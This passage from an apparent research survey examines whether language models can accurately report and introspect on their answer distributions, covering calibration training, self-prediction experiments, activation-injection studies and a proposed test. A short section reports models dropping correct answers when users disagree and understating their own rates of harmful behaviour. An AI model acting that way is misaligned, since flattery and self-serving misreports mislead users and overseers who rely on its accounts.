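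Training on everything at once failed because the model came to state only a handful of different values for the earlier confidence. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between 32 responses to the same question, all of which have the same target for the earlier confidence. If the model states nearly the same value each time, this part of the reward hardly varies and has little influence on training. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the earlier confidence alone first, for 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 in a 30-billion-parameter model.

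On new mathematics problems, the smaller model's later confidence had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence and 0.092 for RLCR. The smaller model's AUROC was 0.806, and its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% after training for correctness alone. The larger model's calibration error was 0.022, but another method reached 0.023 by stating almost the same confidence for every answer, with an AUROC of 0.508.

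To test whether the choice of targets mattered, they swapped the two. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's calibration error, to 0.024, but greatly raised the larger model's, to 0.087. On three other benchmarks, both models had lower calibration error with the original assignment.

These scores are all for the confidence stated after reasoning. The confidence stated before reasoning is more relevant here because its target depends on many traces. Finlay and colleagues report the average of this earlier confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those two averages by accuracy gives the overall averages in the table.

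| Benchmark | 7B: before | 7B: after | 7B: accuracy | 30B: before | 30B: after | 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The smaller model's earlier confidence was about right on average for mathematics and trivia. The larger model's was close to 0.9 on every benchmark, including SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of questions correctly. On SimpleQA, its earlier confidence averaged 0.878 before right answers and 0.876 before wrong ones. The larger model was trained on this number alone for far fewer steps, which may be the cause. It learned to judge a finished answer much better than to predict its success rate across traces.

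### Why these successes leave faithfulness untested

None of the truth-based experiments compares a report with fresh samples of the model's answers to the plain question. A report can match such samples without being calibrated. Suppose a model's samples are split 40%, 30% and 30% among three answers, and the correct answer is among them on only 30% of such questions. A faithful report would give confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to 1, whereas the confidences in a calibrated report would add up to about 0.30. Giving confidences that add up to 1 on HotPotQA-Modified, which Puri and colleagues regard as a failure of calibration, could therefore be correct in a report of the answer distribution.

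The reward also affects which answers the model lists. It gives a point for each correct answer, so the best list for a question with one correct answer contains the three candidates most likely to be correct. These need not be the model's most frequent answers. The format also requires three answers even when the model always gives the same one. In 30 answers to a medical question, the single-answer model gave about four distinct diagnoses on average, while ten lists from the model trained to give three answers contained about eight. The extra diagnoses may be useful to a doctor, but many would not belong in a description of the single-answer model's answers.

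Separate targets for confidence before and after reasoning don't solve this problem, because a success rate, like P(IK), leaves out how the wrong answers are distributed. To test any of these models directly, one could sample the trained model repeatedly with the plain question and calculate the distance between those samples and its stated list, which would take little compute.

### How training changes the distribution

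The comparison samples have to come from the trained model, because training a model to report changes its answers. In Cacioli's exploratory run, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points on TriviaQA and rose from 54.2% to 77.4% on MMLU, the latter perhaps partly because the answer format changed. Labels based on the original model's samples could therefore be out of date by the end of training. Eikema and colleagues checked whether the answers had changed and found little change in their meaning. Finlay and colleagues avoid outdated labels by recalculating the success rate from the current model's responses throughout training, although those responses come from a prompt that also asks for confidence.

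A change in the answers can also make a report look more faithful. Gani and colleagues describe a model that sounded more confident after training on another model's reasoning. Its token-level confidence fell, so its expressed and token-level confidence moved closer together. In two other models, reasoning training added expressions of hesitation that did not correspond to lower internal confidence.

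In the extreme case, a model could learn to give the same answer every time and never hedge. Its reports would then match its samples perfectly, but it would be no better at describing uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prefers a faithfulness score that gives equal weight to each level of confidence, rather than a simple average. That score helps only if the trained model is still uncertain about some answers.

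### Training for faithfulness itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) seems to be the closest attempt to reward faithfulness directly. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as using reinforcement learning to make a model's wording better match the consistency of its samples. On the equal-weight faithfulness score, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.82 and Qwen3 8B reached 0.83. Models trained with Eikema and colleagues' method still expressed the wrong level of confidence when their internal confidence was low, and reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback largely corrected this.

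The scores depend partly on a rewriting model that adds the hedges to the text. Llama scored 0.77 with five example hedges for each level of confidence and 0.82 with twenty. The report also only hedges a given answer, so a high score doesn't show that the model can name the alternatives.

Kirchhof and colleagues mention that a faster version of their metric, which takes less than a minute to compute, could serve as a reward for full reports, but they did not train a model with it. A simpler reward would adapt the Brier penalty by replacing the answer key with a fresh sample of the model's own answers. If the model gives an answer with probability p and reports q for it, the average penalty is

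(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The penalty would also have to apply to answers missing from the list, with q = 0 for each, or the model could avoid it by leaving out Deakin.

If the fresh samples come from a frozen copy of the original model, p(1 − p) is fixed, and the model can reduce the penalty only by reporting that copy's answers more accurately. If they come from the model being trained, it can also reduce the penalty by making its answers less varied. With p = 0.7, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and it falls to zero if the model learns to always answer Barton. Using a frozen copy removes this incentive, but the trained model then learns to describe the original model's answers, which may differ from its own.

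## Whether an accurate report would show introspection

Suppose that, after training, a model reports 70% for Barton, 20% for Deakin and 10% for Fisher, and these figures closely match its fresh samples. That is enough for a user who wants to know which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the model used introspection. It might have summarised earlier samples, inferred the numbers from its own reasoning, or learned which prime ministers people tend to confuse.

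### What counts as introspection

The least demanding definition of introspection is accurate self-prediction. Naphade and colleagues call a model introspective about a property of its behaviour if it can compute that property accurately without writing out any reasoning. Here the property would be the answer distribution.

Privileged access also requires that outsiders do worse. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model does not when given the same query and the first model's training data. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because the name is likely to be in the training data or the prompt.

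A causal definition asks where the report comes from. Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, considers this too weak and sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed.
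- Internality: the state's influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state into words.

To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because of that tendency.

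The table applies the definitions to three ways of producing a correct report.

| How the model gets the report | Accurate self-prediction | Privileged access | Caused by the state, without passing through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises its own samples | yes | no | no |
| Reads its own reasoning trace | yes | no, unless it beats an outside reader | no, unless it also uses its activations |
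| Answers before any reasoning | yes | possible | possible |

Anyone who had the same ten samples could write the same summary. An outsider could also read the trace, as GPT-4o-mini did when it recovered much of DeepSeek's confidence signal. A model that rereads its own trace still has the activations it computed while writing, so it could in principle do better than an outside reader. Experiments would have to show that it does.

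A report made before any reasoning can't depend on samples or a trace, but it may still fail both stricter definitions. An outsider can guess from a question's wording that answers about an obscure date will vary. A model could also have memorised a correct description of its habits that would stay the same even if the habits changed.

Lindsey prefers a version of privileged access in which the model's method must be more reliable than any method that a third party without special knowledge could use with equal or less computation. A report from one short generation could meet this standard even though anyone could learn the same distribution from fifty samples, because generating fifty samples takes more computation. The report would not meet it if a small outside model could predict the distribution equally well from the question.

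He would also reserve the word "introspection" for access to current internal states, and call predictions of what a model would do in a hypothetical case "self-modelling". An answer distribution describes what would happen in other runs, so by his definition even a perfect report of it is introspective only if it draws on something present in the network at the time, such as the signal that semantic entropy probes detect.

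### Models that predict themselves and each other

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical outputs without reasoning first. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would write if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also ran the experiment with the two models' roles swapped. The table gives accuracy on new kinds of task.

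| Model being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of data doesn't explain why it did worse than Llama. But self-prediction depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time.

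Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions matched the whole distribution of its answers. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. They sampled each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. On animal lists, self-prediction training reduced the mean absolute deviation from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained to predict another model still had a deviation of 21.3. The training examples came from temperature 0, so they contained no information about the less likely answers.

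Each prediction was one letter, so no single output stated a distribution. The experimenters got the 70% by counting many predictions. If a model silently chose an animal each time and gave the second letter of its name, its predictions would vary exactly as its answers do, even if it could never state "70%" in any one run.

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, called self-simulation. The network computes what it would say and then computes a property of that output, without writing anything. This would explain why the trained models could not beat a simple baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. An answer that follows hundreds of tokens of reasoning also comes at the end of a long output, so self-simulation probably can't produce an accurate report in that case.

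In another experiment, they fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, with no questions about the model itself. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so its reports seem to have changed along with the state they described.

But fine-tuning can also change a report directly. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it was not trained on. It had apparently linked the new words to questions about its output as well as to the original prompts. Such a link could explain part of Binder and colleagues' result, but only if it extended to prompts outside the training set.

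Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. It may therefore predict itself well for the same reason that it predicts its close relatives well. To test this, they used 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured a direct preference,

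D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

and a prompted preference M, the corresponding difference between the answers "1" and "2" when the prompt asked about the sentences. They then calculated the correlation between model A's M and model B's D for every combination of models, including A with itself.

If models have privileged access, a model's prompted preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. The closest comparisons were between OLMo models that differed only in their random starting weights. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Models did not match themselves significantly better than they matched these near-identical models or other members of their family. Only unrelated models had a significantly lower correlation, by 0.03. When Song and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the models' direct preferences,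 self-matches were slightly worse than expected. A simpler task, choosing the next word, gave the same result, even with random strings of words that had no right answer.

The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models that were not trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues found little ability to do so before fine-tuning. But GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so Llama's large advantage in predicting its own behavior could come partly from being more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. A fairer comparison would train a model very similar to Llama to predict Llama.

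In Lindsey's interpretation, models represent themselves better than others do because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. The same seems true for answer distributions. The weights that lead a model to say "Deakin" in 20% of runs would also influence any list of likely answers it wrote, so the list could include Deakin without the model having consulted its own probabilities.

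### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

Naphade and colleagues came closest to testing the question directly, by giving models ethical dilemmas. They generated 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. They kept the 196 on which three judge models gave sufficiently different probabilities for the two actions.

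The prediction prompt told a model that it was about to solve the dilemma step by step and asked for the probabilities that its "future self" would state. It also told the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model". GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its later conclusions than its immediate answers were, perhaps only because the predictions were more cautious.

Naphade and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B's internals to find out how the prediction prompt worked. In one layer, the prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text. Copying this wider attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs. They suggest that the prompt makes the model analyze the dilemma more broadly, as reasoning would. If so, the model may predict its conclusion better because it considers more of the problem,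 without representing its own future choices.

They also report that, across four tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The size of this advantage is less clear. Their benchmark table lists scores for ten models and a separate score for self-prediction. If the ten scores are for predicting other models, as the separate row suggests, the results compare as follows.

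| Task | Self-prediction | Average of ten models | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given word of the response | 54.6% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Choice after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Which prompt produced a text | 39.1% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| A word from written clues | 94.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |

Self-prediction had an advantage of about six points for choices made after reasoning, but Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better. On two of the other tasks, self-prediction scored below the average.

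The choice of dilemmas could give models an advantage in predicting themselves without any privileged access. Because dilemmas were included only if the judges disagreed, models probably disagreed on them more than usual. A model that always assumed others would decide as it does would then predict itself well and other models badly. The published prompts encourage this assumption by addressing every model as "yourself". A control like Song and colleagues' would show whether the advantage remains when two models make similar choices.

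### Asking about AI models in general

A model's report could be accurate because it is based on information about how AI models usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this with nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

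| Source of the prediction | Description of the situation only | Exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only 0.02. Models also showed no special access to their own behaviour when given records of it. A model that saw its own record predicted its other rates with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached 0.28.

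If all models behaved alike, self-knowledge would have nothing to add to general knowledge. The paper estimates how much is specific to each model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The estimate was about 0.04 for academic ability but reached about 0.97 on some tests of how models follow policies while using tools. There was plenty for models to know about themselves on those tests, and their self-reports were still poor. However, they saw only the start of each tool-use task, so they also had to forecast a long interaction.

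These evaluations measure behaviour under pressure, which models had a reason to misreport. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. That bias may not affect a question about prime ministers. But a list of plausible answers could come from general knowledge rather than introspection, as many of the lists in the SelfReflect benchmark seem to.

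### Changing an internal state

Lindsey avoids some of these problems by altering a model's activations while leaving its text unchanged. To obtain a vector for a concept such as "bread", he recorded Claude's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts", added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

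Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful trials, Claude reported an injection before it wrote the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The vectors also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

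Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a report on an answer's probability. He inserted the unlikely word "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if he injected the vector for "bread" into its activations from before the reply. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

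A reader would see the same transcript in both conditions. To respond differently, Claude must have used its earlier activations, apparently as evidence of what it had been likely to say. This may be very crude access to an answer distribution, since it separates an expected reply from an unexpected one but doesn't provide a percentage or a list of alternatives.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how much such experiments establish. In their view, introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents facts about its own representations. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold would detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own thoughts.

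Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting injections at a fair rate with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues also added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Both models labelled many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of intervention apart. This suggests the models detect that something is unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from an injection.

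Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found further evidence for a general anomaly signal. Large open models could detect that a concept had been injected even when they could not reliably name it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald still regard this as introspection and argue that it fits leading theories in philosophy and psychology.

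Singh and colleagues also re-examined tasks in which models predict labels that experimenters derive from their activations. In one, the label showed how strongly a model held to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own label with 48% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 57% using only the network's initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". A model could likewise predict its answer distribution without introspection, because a question's wording may reveal how widely the answers will vary.

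Later studies try to rule out a general response to any disturbance by asking the model where the change occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and scored only the first token of the answer. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models identified the position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The experimenters had selected concepts that the models located well, so the rates would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts.

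Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. Changing the outputs of "gate heads" affected whether a model reported any position. Redirecting the attention of "router heads" usually changed which position it reported. The dispute between Zou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues is partly about the definition of introspective access. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count if the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through written text and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

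Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that locating a change in a model's activations may be easier than it seems. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear probe to identify which sentence it was.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
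| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. The probe could partly locate the change even before training, so an injection seems to leave a simple signal that a model can later learn to report. A model that learns to report this signal may not be able to report other internal quantities. In the middle row, the model still couldn't report what the probe could read.

Supporters of introspection can fairly say that these reports depend on information absent from the text, that the effect appears in several families of models, and that experimenters can identify components that control it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays another argument that models detect injections. A vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of being injected, so a model that reports an injection must do more than express the vector's content.

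Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that the model represents its own states as such. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can sometimes identify a concept injected during an earlier turn, after the injection has ended. It separates several explanations, including a bias towards certain words, detection of something unusual without identifying what it is, and later processing that only reads the injected representation. It concludes that none of its results requires a process that monitors the representation as such. Singh and colleagues likewise claim only that current evidence doesn't establish this ability, not that models lack it.

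For answer distributions, the sceptics have the stronger case so far. An injected concept is a large, artificial disturbance at one point in the network, whereas a 20% chance of answering "Deakin" is a normal feature of the model, and much of it may depend on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written. Nobody seems to have shown that a model can read such a probability from its own activations and report it.

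### Designing a decisive test

An experimenter could combine the controls from these studies in one test. The reference for each question would be about 200 reasoning runs with the plain prompt, which would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a true share of 70%. The test would then have five parts:

1. Match the questions. Pair questions on the same topic that other models find equally hard and answer with similar variety. The tested model should split 70–20–10 on one question and 95–4–1 on the other. A predictor that relies on topic and difficulty will give nearly the same report for both.
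2. Ask for the report before any reasoning. The prompt should ask how many of 100 fresh runs would give each answer. The experimenter should score each report separately by its total variation distance from the samples.
3. Add a reader control. In a second condition, the model reports after one reasoning trace, and a capable outside model reads the same trace and makes the same report. Only an advantage over this reader could indicate access beyond the text.
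4. Compare other predictors. These should include a constant guess, the same question about AI models in general, and other models trained on the tested model's answer distributions. At least one should be a near-twin with different starting weights.
5. Change the distribution from inside. The experimenter steers the activations without changing the text, draws new samples with the steering in place, and asks for a new report under the same steering.

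The intervention needs to make answers more consistent in some trials and less consistent in others. Suppose Barton's original share is 70%, and the question is how many of 100 runs would give the most frequent answer, without naming it. One intervention moves probability to Deakin, who becomes the most frequent answer at 50%. Another raises Barton to 95%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Intervention | Share of the most frequent answer | Report that follows the distribution | Report from a general alarm |
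|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Towards Deakin | 50% | 50% | below 70% |
| Towards Barton | 95% | 95% | below 70% |

A model that only detects something unusual might lower its confidence in both cases. A tendency to say "Deakin" would not explain a report of 50 rather than 90, because the model is asked only for a number. An outsider who sees only the text has no basis for changing the report. The experimenter would also inject random vectors of the same size that don't change the answers, and the reports shouldn't change either.

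If a model's reports beat the other predictors and tracked the effects of both interventions, they would meet the standards of privileged access and grounding. For short answers, self-simulation could still explain the result, because the network might compute the answer probabilities internally and convert them into a percentage. This explanation would be less plausible for answers that follow long reasoning traces, because a network can't reproduce such traces in one forward pass. An accurate report made before the reasoning would then suggest that the network had learned a shortcut for estimating how often its traces reach each answer.

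Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model represented its distribution as its own. Researchers could investigate this by looking for components that affect the report but not the answers, much as gate heads control whether a model reports an injection. If disabling such components made the reports inaccurate while fresh samples still split 70–20–10, the network would have a separate process for reporting its distribution. Even then, researchers would need to establish what that process represents, because a simple readout of the answer probabilities could also be separate from the components that produce the answers.
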